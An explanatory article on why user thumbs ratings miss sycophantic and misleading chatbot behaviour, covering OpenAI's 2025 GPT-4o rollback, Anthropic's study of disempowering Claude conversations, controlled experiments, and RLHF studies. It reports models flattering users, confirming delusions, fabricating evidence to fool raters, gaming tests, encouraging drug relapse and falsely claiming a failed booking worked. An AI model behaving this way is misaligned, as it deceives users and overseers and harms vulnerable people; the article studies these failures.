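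OpenAI had to weigh good test results and positive signals from users against the subjective doubts of some expert testers. It launched the update because of the user signals, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI and some of its employees differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said the model felt off because it prolonged conversations too much and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests. If the employees are right,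 OpenAI's staff had already identified the harm, and the mistake was to give users' approval more weight than the warning.

The expert testers were right this time, but OpenAI does not report how often testers feel that a model is slightly off and the release then goes well. Without that false-alarm rate, one correct warning is weak evidence that expert testers reliably detect harm.

### Ratings as a training signal and as a launch test

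User ratings failed both in training, where they probably rewarded the model for flattery, and in the A/B test, where they helped make the flattering model look good.

Either failure could have happened without the other. If OpenAI had never trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and GPT-4o had become sycophantic for some other reason, it would presumably still have done well in the A/B test, because users liked the way it talked. Removing the ratings from training would therefore not have made user approval a safe launch test. And if a separate sycophancy test had stopped the launch, the faulty training signal would have harmed few people outside the company.

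Using similar ratings to train and test a model also weakens the test. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings pushes the model towards whatever users approve of, so a better score afterwards may show only that the training worked. A larger A/B test would only have measured the same misleading approval more precisely.

OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as the BlenderBot 3 data also suggest. But users who enjoy flattery have no reason to give a flattering response a thumbs-down.

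The automated checks missed the problem too. None of them tested for sycophancy, so the episode can't show whether automated checks detect it better or worse than users do. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of the launch review.

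### How public complaints exposed the problem

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend it monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, as a quick partial fix, the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

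Users had begun complaining right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's most vocal users protested that ChatGPT was showering them with unearned praise and calling them geniuses. As a joke, somebody proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential.

Users helped catch the problem within days, even though users in the trial had approved of the model. Differences between written complaints and private ratings probably explain much of this. The person asking about soggy cereal already knew the idea was bad, unlike most people who ask for business advice. A written complaint also identifies the fault, which a thumbs-down does not.

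When a user posts an exchange publicly, people who aren't being flattered can judge it. They can also ask the same question and compare answers, so many separate conversations become evidence about one behaviour. Private thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't allow this. The timing of the update also helped, because the new version reached ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users over two days, and people could compare it with the version they had used the week before and with the answers others were getting.

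OpenAI does not say how much the complaints contributed compared with its own monitoring, which may have included thumbs ratings given after the launch. Users who complain are a self-selected group, like those who press the rating buttons, though they happened to be right about this update.

The complaints exposed a sudden change better than a longer-running problem. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. The company kept the March version because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe ChatGPT as an echo chamber for some people throughout that spring and summer. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of those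 people were hospitalised and three died. These cases are not enough to establish how much of the harm sycophancy caused, but they are a reason to doubt that removing the most absurd flattery solved the problem.

Some of the earliest evidence of harm came in praise from users. In March, Altman and other leaders received a flood of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Anyone reading the emails could see that they were worrying, but a thumbs-up from the same people would have counted in the model's favour. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it did not see how widespread the problem was.

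Other users recognise the harm only after acting on the advice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of written discussions about ChatGPT, quotes a user whom the chatbot's sycophancy had convinced that a project would succeed. If that user had given a thumbs-up at the time, it would have reflected misplaced confidence. OpenAI similarly admitted in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 10% of the discussions in the study were positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 1.3% reported a loss of trust. These percentages cover only what people chose to write about, so they do not show how many users noticed the problem.

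### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, add sycophancy evaluations to the launch review and announce even subtle updates. In its first post, it had promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when it used feedback.

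The company did build a sycophancy evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a safety report, gives scores on conversations resembling real ones, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the new chat model than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The April A/B test had lacked this kind of measurement, which covers what the model tells people as well as whether they like it.

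OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so the model may have achieved these results partly by learning to satisfy the scoring system, much as GPT-4o may have learned to earn thumbs-up ratings. The card's discussion of sycophancy doesn't compare the scores with human judgements. It also gives no score for the withdrawn April version, so readers cannot tell whether the new test would have flagged that version.

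OpenAI's later tests moved towards harms that sycophancy can contribute to. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes OpenAI's work with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, and introduces a test for emotional reliance that uses language models as graders. By August 2026, the system card for ChatGPT's new default models, *GPT-5.6* (2026), had no separate section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it internally, but outsiders cannot use that card to check whether the improvement has lasted.

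The same card describes another disagreement between checks. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of responses from the new GPT-5.6 Sol complied with OpenAI's policy, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments and would investigate the discrepancy. OpenAI again weighed live results against a warning from another check, but this time it reported looking for bad responses rather than user approval.

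OpenAI also uses user feedback to find difficult test cases, then checks the model's answers separately rather than treating user approval as proof of quality. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test on past conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. The new model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims. In the GPT-5.6 tests, a language model with web access checked the answers. This approach can work well for errors that users notice, but it leaves out the ones they don't.

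### Users' protests when GPT-4o was withdrawn

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered the new model safer, while some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. After a backlash, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, then permanently withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'*).

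When OpenAI (2026) announced the withdrawal, it wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes free users, it understates the model's appeal, because only subscribers could use the restored version. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* gives another reason, reported by The Wall Street Journal: officials said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm hard to contain. One man told the Journal that the model had talked him out of suicide. A California judge had already consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harms involving ChatGPT users.

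Users had reasons to protest beyond a liking for flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some had built GPT-4o into their work and others had grown attached to it as a companion. It also found that losing the choice of model turned their grievances into a protest about fairness and autonomy. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), about 15% of the classifiable posts from the campaign described experiences with the model, and nearly 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI.

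Like the complaints of April 2025, these protests were public, written and easy to compare, but the protesters asked OpenAI to keep a model that its own officials were struggling to make safe. The protests were good evidence of what the model's supporters valued, but not of whether it was harming other people. OpenAI says that feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI also continued to treat popularity as a measure of success. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

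## Harmful advice that users approve of: Claude ratings and controlled experiments

OpenAI did not publish the ratings that led it to release the sycophantic GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot check how users rated the flattering answers in particular. Sharma and colleagues, however, looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could leave users with false beliefs or take decisions away from them, then checked whether users had given those conversations a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Researchers at Stanford instead ran experiments that randomly assigned people to talk to a flattering AI or a critical one.

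### Disempowerment potential

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone really values or what they did after the chat, the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could have one of these effects. A medical appointment also has this potential, because the doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it, but whether it causes harm depends on how the doctor behaves.

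There are three forms:

- *Reality distortion potential* arises when the assistant could lead the user to believe something false. In one group of severe cases, Claude told users that coincidences and technical glitches proved that people were stalking them or spying on them.
- *Value judgement distortion potential* arises when the user hands moral judgements over to the assistant. In one group of conversations about relationships, users asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them to leave.
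- *Action distortion potential* arises when the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values. Claude wrote whole romantic exchanges for some users, including how many hours to wait before replying, and they appeared to send the messages word for word.

Each form has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate and confirming a delusion is severe. Role-play doesn't count if the user knows it is role-play, and a user who keeps pushing back usually lowers the level.

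This definition covers more than sycophancy, and a conversation can meet it without harming anyone. A user who regularly asks Claude to settle moral questions could reach the moderate level for value judgements even if Claude's answers were wise.

### How the researchers found and labelled the conversations

Nobody could read enough conversations by hand, and privacy rules limited what staff could see. The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which language models read the transcripts and people see only summaries. The analysis had three main stages:

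1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, screened out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as routine coding, along with those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, read the rest and assigned a severity level for each form. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, such as the user being in distress or emotionally attached to the AI.
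3. Opus wrote a summary of the behaviour in each conversation, software clustered similar summaries, and a language model described each cluster. The examples above come from those descriptions.

To validate the severity labels, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 labels. Opus chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". The test of user ratings separates mild cases from moderate ones, so a one-level error can put a conversation in the wrong group.

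The researchers tested the screening model on 5,000 rated conversations. It kept 88% of those in which Opus found moderate or severe potential. The test compares one Claude model with another, so it cannot reveal harmful conversations that both miss.

The team then ran the analysis on 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for each of the other two forms was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

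Reality distortion most often occurred when Claude agreed with a false belief the user already held, and Claude rarely invented the belief itself. Most users in these conversations sought validation and then built on it, so their beliefs usually grew more elaborate as the conversation went on.

### How users rated them

Anthropic keeps user-rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues could run the same classifier on 563,612 of them, from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of the whole set and to a higher share of conversations with moderate or severe potential, for all three forms. The researchers plot the three rates without stating them in the text. They report that the pattern was consistent across topics.

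Thumbs-down ratings were therefore worse than chance for finding this kind of harm, because it appeared in a smaller share of thumbs-down conversations than of rated conversations overall.

Part of the gap may come from timing. The monthly share of thumbs-up ratings rose from between 73% and 76% in late 2024 to about 84% in October 2025. Conversations with disempowerment potential also increased over this period, especially after May 2025, so the flagged conversations came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall.

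Suppose that 80% of the flagged conversations (an invented figure) date from March 2025 or later, compared with 62% of the whole set, and that users rated them exactly like the other conversations from the same month. The flagged conversations would then have a thumbs-up rate of about 81%, above the 79.8% baseline, even though users had no preference for them. The difference in dates could raise the rate by at most about four percentage points, because no month's average was above 83.7%. The researchers checked for differences between topics but do not report a comparison within months.

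Even if timing explained the whole gap, the ratings would still be useless for detecting these harms. Sharma and colleagues argue more cautiously that if users noticed disempowerment potential and disliked it, the ratings should show it. The data show no sign of such dislike.

The ratings have other weaknesses as evidence:

- A user presses the button under one response, but the classifier judged the conversation leading up to it. Someone might approve of a good recipe at the end of a conversation in which Claude had earlier encouraged a delusion.
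- Nobody rated an alternative. The data cannot show whether the same user would have liked a more candid answer just as much.
- Self-selection affects which conversations get a rating. About 22% of the rated conversations in the screening test got past the screening model, compared with 7% of ordinary conversations in December 2025. The periods differ, but a gap that large suggests that people are much more likely to rate conversations about personal matters.

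The researchers also compared each topic's monthly popularity with its monthly rate of disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. These correlations are weak evidence that people are drawn to riskier conversations, and they add very little to the evidence from ratings. Each rests on about 14 monthly figures, and disempowerment potential was rising throughout, so any topic that grew over the period would tend to show a positive correlation and any topic that shrank a negative one.

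Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which made the assistant, held the data and built the model that labelled the data. The result is unflattering to the company, so it doesn't look like marketing. Outsiders cannot inspect the transcripts, but the researchers published their classification prompts so that others could run the same analysis on other assistants.

### When users notice the harm

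Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had happened. The thumbs-up rate was above the baseline when users had adopted a false belief, but well below it when they had acted against their own values or taken on a value judgement that was not theirs.

The difference makes sense if users mark down only the harm they can see. A person who sends an ex-partner a message that Claude wrote soon finds out how the ex-partner takes it. Some users came back to say that they regretted it instantly, or that the message "wasn't me". Someone who comes to believe in a conspiracy against them gets no such correction, and the conversation feels to them like a discovery. In the December conversations, some users acted on such beliefs by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Although they were among the users with the most reason to complain, most of them still expressed these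 beliefs afterwards.

But this result comes partly from how the researchers defined the cases. They recognised harmful actions largely by expressions of regret, and a user who has just expressed regret is likely to press thumbs-down. They recognised false beliefs partly by statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which a satisfied user would make. They would not have counted a user who sent a disastrous message and never mentioned it again. The split therefore shows only that ratings follow how users feel about a harm at the time, and that some seriously misled users feel grateful. It is not evidence that users generally notice bad actions and miss false beliefs.

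The result for value judgements is the least reliable. The researchers tuned their prompts for false beliefs and harmful actions on a handful of real examples, but found none for value judgements. The classifier later found none among the 1.5 million December conversations either.

As with ChatGPT's flattery, users may regret following Claude's advice only after they have rated it. The researchers note that these users may never return to the conversation to mention their regret, so they consider their rates of realised harm (0.048% of December conversations for false beliefs and 0.018% for actions) probable underestimates.

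### A test of Anthropic's preference model

Companies often use human feedback indirectly, by training a *preference model* on people's comparisons of responses. The model predicts which response people would prefer, and its scores guide the training of the assistant. If people tend to approve of disempowering answers, a preference model might learn to give such answers high scores.

To test this, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with a message that could prompt a disempowering reply, such as a request to confirm a suspicion. They kept the 360 most likely to prompt such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus labelled whether each reply supported disempowerment.

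The researchers used a procedure called *best-of-N*, which takes N of the replies and picks the one that the preference model scores highest. They then measured how often the winner was disempowering. As N grows from 1 to 32, the model's scores have more influence on which reply wins, so the share of disempowering winners would rise if the model tended to score such replies higher than others and fall if it scored them lower. The share stayed roughly level, which suggests that the preference model, trained by Anthropic to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, neither encouraged nor discouraged this behaviour much.

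This result is milder than the thumbs data would suggest, but the preference model still gave almost no warning of the problem. The 360 conversations were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so they do not show how the preference model behaves in ordinary use. The labels were also noisy, and the researchers found similar replies labeled differently for no apparent reason.

Some of the published examples raise doubts about whether the "disempowering" label always marks a harm. In one, a user with a report due has not eaten by 1pm, cannot think straight and asks Claude to just decide for them. Both replies advise eating first, then returning to the report. One gives direct orders, and Opus labelled it disempowering. The other ends by asking the user what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the direct reply at 0.84 and the other at −0.14, and many tired, hungry users would also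 prefer the direct reply.

### What happens when chance decides who gets flattered

In the Claude data, users who received validating answers may have differed from other users in ways that also affected their ratings. For example, someone who confides in a chatbot about a break-up may be both more eager for reassurance and more likely to give a thumbs-up. Random assignment addresses this problem by making the users who get the flattering AI similar, on average, to those who don't. Any difference in ratings that is too large to be chance must then come from how the AI behaved. Random assignment also lets researchers compare how similar people rate different kinds of answers, which the Claude data did not allow.

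*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March, reports three experiments of this kind with 2,405 participants in the United States. Two of the experiments, with 1,604 of the participants, had already appeared in a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose four posts in which the forum had ruled against the poster but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read one of these posts, followed by a reply that either defended the poster or agreed with the forum. They wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, then rated how right they felt, how willing they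 were to repair the relationship, and how good the reply was. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, while the other varied whether participants were told that a person or an AI had written it.

In the third experiment, which was closer to real use, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. GPT-4o had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified in one group, and as unreasonable and unjustified in the other.

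| Effect of the sycophantic AI | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The percentages compare average scores on a seven-point scale with those of the group that got the critical AI. The effects were smallest, though still statistically significant, when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. Participants' messages to the other person showed the same pattern. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

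Participants still rated the sycophantic answers higher, by 9% in the live chat and by 9% to 15% across the three experiments. In the live chat, they also reported 8% more trust in the AI's competence and 9% more in its integrity, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

A 9% difference is small compared with the variation between individual ratings. In the live chat it was 0.46 points out of seven, and the published margin of error implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points. If you picked one participant from each group at random, the one with the sycophantic AI would give the higher score only about 59% of the time. But because participants tended to like the harmful output more, averaging the scores of 400 people in each group reliably ranks the sycophantic AI first.

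All the participants were paid. Those who read about somebody else's dispute were similar to paid raters, while those in the live chat asked about their own lives, as users do. Both groups preferred sycophantic answers. The study required a rating from everyone in the live chat, so the result cannot be due to satisfied people being more likely to leave one.

The experiments also suggest why ratings fail here. The sycophantic AI made participants more convinced that they were right, which changed the standard by which they judged its answers. An answer that agreed with them would naturally have seemed good to them. The AI was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which would have given participants a reason to doubt its answers.

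Being sceptical of the AI didn't protect people either. Participants rated a reply lower when they thought an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but the reply influenced their view of the dispute just as much. Stanford (2026) reports in its own news account of the research that participants described the sycophantic and critical AIs as objective at the same rate, which suggests that they couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable. This evidence is indirect, because nobody asked them to identify the sycophantic AI.

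### Flattery compared with condemnation

None of the three experiments had a neutral condition. In the live chat, the critical AI was told to judge the participant's behaviour "morally unacceptable", whatever the participant had done. The sycophantic AI was much more typical, endorsing users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Participants may therefore have marked down an unusually harsh chatbot as much as they rewarded a flattering one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral condition and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as agreement.

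The live chat also had no reference label, because nobody outside the conversations judged who had been at fault. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict served as the label, and the team's broader findings held up when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead. The researchers had deliberately asked live chat participants for ambiguous conflicts, so some of them were presumably in the right. For those people, the sycophantic AI gave the correct answer, and the critical one may have talked them into an apology they didn't owe. The experiment shows that a chatbot's stance can change how willing people are to make amends, but not how often the change was for the worse. It also measured only what people intended to do, and stating an intention to apologise is easier than apologising.

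A later experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), added a neutral option. Its 500 participants talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI attracted 54.6% of them, compared with the third it would have attracted if all three had been equally popular. The preference for flattery therefore held even when a neutral AI was available, though nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two.

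In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found contrary evidence. They gave 1,500 participants AI advice on 30 kinds of decision drawn from economics and other social sciences. The AI was measurably sycophantic, flattering people and offering more arguments for the option they already favoured. Yet on average its advice moved people away from their initial leanings, which most of the experts surveyed beforehand had not predicted. Participants also did not prefer a more sycophantic version.

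The two sets of results on judgement conflict less than they appear to. Conlon and Schwardmann measured how far advice moved people from their initial views, and even a flattering adviser can mention something they hadn't thought of. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering adviser with a critical one. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their AI more sycophantic, it moved people less far from their initial views, which fits Cheng and colleagues' results.

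The disagreement about what people *like* is harder to explain. Flattery may appeal most when people ask whether they behaved badly, and matter less when they are choosing between options in a decision problem. No study has tested this directly, but it would fit the Claude data, where disempowerment potential was concentrated in conversations about personal life. For now, the finding that approval can rise with harm is best supported for personal and emotional advice, and it may not hold for every kind of output.

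### Whether users may reasonably want such answers

A user might know that a chatbot is taking their side, and want it to. After an argument with a sister, people often call the friend who will agree with them. If users are doing the same with chatbots, a high rating accurately shows that they got what they wanted, and the researchers are wrong to treat it as a failure.

The researchers concede part of this. Sharma and colleagues write that their findings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and do not regard deference as harmful in itself. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, Meng accepted that the Stanford experiments established cause and effect but questioned their methods and interpretation. In their reply, Cheng and colleagues agreed that how often an AI should side with its user depends on its role. People use the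 same chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant, and they expect different amounts of agreement from each, so any single human standard of comparison is imperfect. This particularly weakens one of the article's headline figures, that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

The evidence is mixed on whether users recognize sycophancy. In the experiment with three AIs, people who chose the sycophantic one tended to say that it had understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and less likely than those who chose the challenging AI to say that it gave the most objective advice. This suggests they knew fairly well that they were choosing it for company rather than advice. But they had tried all three styles in a row and could compare them. In the Stanford live chat,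 each person met only one AI, and some of those who got the sycophantic one praised its honesty and lack of bias. Ordinary users are nearly always in a similar position to the Stanford participants, because they see one answer and rate it.

The objection is also stronger for some harms than others. It is strong when only comfort is at stake, or when a busy user wants someone else to decide what to have for lunch. It is weaker for a quarrel, because the person who doesn't get an apology is also harmed and can't rate the response. It hardly applies to users who came to believe that strangers were spying on them. Many of them asked Claude whether they were crazy. They may have hoped for reassurance, but the question was factual, and a false answer did not give them what they had asked for.

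A thumbs-up looks the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, a company would need to know what the user wanted from the conversation and how things turned out. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users periodically. Asking a week later how the message was received would reveal some of the regret users feel after rating. It would reveal much less about harm to people who still hold the false belief, since they would probably give the conversation another thumbs-up.

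## How training on ratings makes failures harder to see

Companies also train models on ratings. If that training rewards approval, it discourages the errors that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss. OpenAI's use of thumbs data in April 2025 may have had this effect, but the company published too little to show whether it did. Researchers can test for the effect directly by using tasks with known answers.

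### Two ways to earn approval

Training makes answers more likely when raters, or a preference model that imitates them, score them highly. But raters can only reward answers that look correct to them. Let *c* be the share of answers that are correct, *a* the share of correct answers that raters approve, and *m* the share of wrong answers that they approve. The overall approval rate is then

$$A = c\,a + (1-c)\,m$$

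Training can raise *A* by making the model right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing, and it will tend towards whichever is easier. Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones (*m*). One more percentage point of correct answers raises approval by half a point, and so does a one-point rise in *m*. But as wrong answers become more convincing, the model gains less approval from being right. If *m* climbs to 70%, another point of correct answers adds only 0.2 points.

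Raters may well catch a smaller share of errors after training, but that isn't always bad news. Imagine 100 answers, of which 40 are wrong. Thirty of the errors are obvious, and raters catch 80% of those. Ten are subtle, and raters catch 20%. Training then removes 25 of the obvious errors, either by teaching the model the correct answers or by teaching it to make the same mistakes in a subtler way. If raters approve every correct answer, the results are:

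| | Before training | Model learns the correct answers | Model learns to disguise its errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| Errors that raters catch | 26 | 6 | 11 |
| Errors that raters miss | 14 | 9 | 29 |
| Detection rate | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| Approval rate | 74% | 94% | 89% |

Whether the model learns the correct answers or learns to disguise its mistakes, approval rises and the detection rate falls. But missed errors fall by a third in the first case and double in the second. A company that sees only the approval rate can't tell which has happened.

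### An experiment with paid raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small open models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's judgements.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text). Llama-2-7B chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The reference label came from three to five people who had answered without a time limit. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote a program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

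The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One was trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, which are close to ordinary user ratings because people on that website ask their own questions and pick the better of two answers. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

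Paid raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 raters for the reading task were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per answer. The 10 raters for the programming task were engineering and computer science students with Python experience. They had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

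| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Detection rate | 59.0% → 34.9% | 53.3% → 29.8% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

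The models' correctness barely changed after training. Wen and colleagues report that the "false positive rate" rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 percentage points on APPS, which are relative increases of 50% to 62%. They use the term for the share of wrong answers that raters approved, which is 100% minus the detection rate and is unrelated to the false-alarm rate.

This comparison covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had two options, so the model must have chosen the same wrong one both times, and only its argument had changed. The raters therefore didn't miss more errors simply because the model had stopped making the easy ones. They weren't trying less hard either, since reading raters used their full three minutes in both conditions and programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs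 (558 seconds against 540).

Training made the reading model better at defending wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other partway through an argument, which raters found easy to catch. After training, it argued consistently for its choice, using invented quotations, selective evidence or subtle errors about cause and effect. On a question about open-access publishing, it made up economic statistics, and a rater wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct.

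The programming model learned to pass the tests that people tend to write. In one case, its program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, yet failed the rater's first test. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their own tests.

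As a control, the researchers trained models on the true answers. Those models became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

### A dispute over how the models were trained

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reading model had almost no chance to learn the correct answers. The training program cut each story to less than a tenth of the average story length, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the story, so they could only reward arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

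The critics then repeated the Chatbot Arena version, giving both the model and its reward model the full story. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original result depended partly on the older model or some other detail of the setup.

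*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They say they chose to withhold the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check a long source. This is a reasonable argument for studying hurried raters, but it does not justify training a model on questions it cannot answer. The original paper also presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention the cuts or the missing story.

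The critique has gaps too. It reran only one of the three training setups and used no human raters. Even at 72% accuracy, the model still made errors, and the critics did not test whether people would miss more of them than before. In the programming task, they found milder cuts that left about 30% of the problem descriptions incomplete, but they wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these cuts explained most of the effect.

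The 24-point rise is therefore a poor estimate of what competent training does. It shows what can happen when a model cannot find the right answer and the scorer cannot check it. The rerun fits this explanation, because the model learned to answer correctly once it had the information it needed. Users who don't know the answer to their own question resemble the reward model that wasn't given the story. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on feedback can reward misleading people, and they regard training on users' feedback as the case where this has already happened.

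### Models that mislead only the users who reward it

Training on user ratings adds a risk that training on paid ratings mostly avoids. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves during a conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to use this information. (Carroll also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues.)

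They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, who were played by another language model and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to produce more of what had earned a thumbs-up, and repeated the cycle. There were four kinds of conversation:

- Users with a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs, gave better ratings when the chatbot supported it. The model learned to encourage them.
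- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to question whether they should travel at all.
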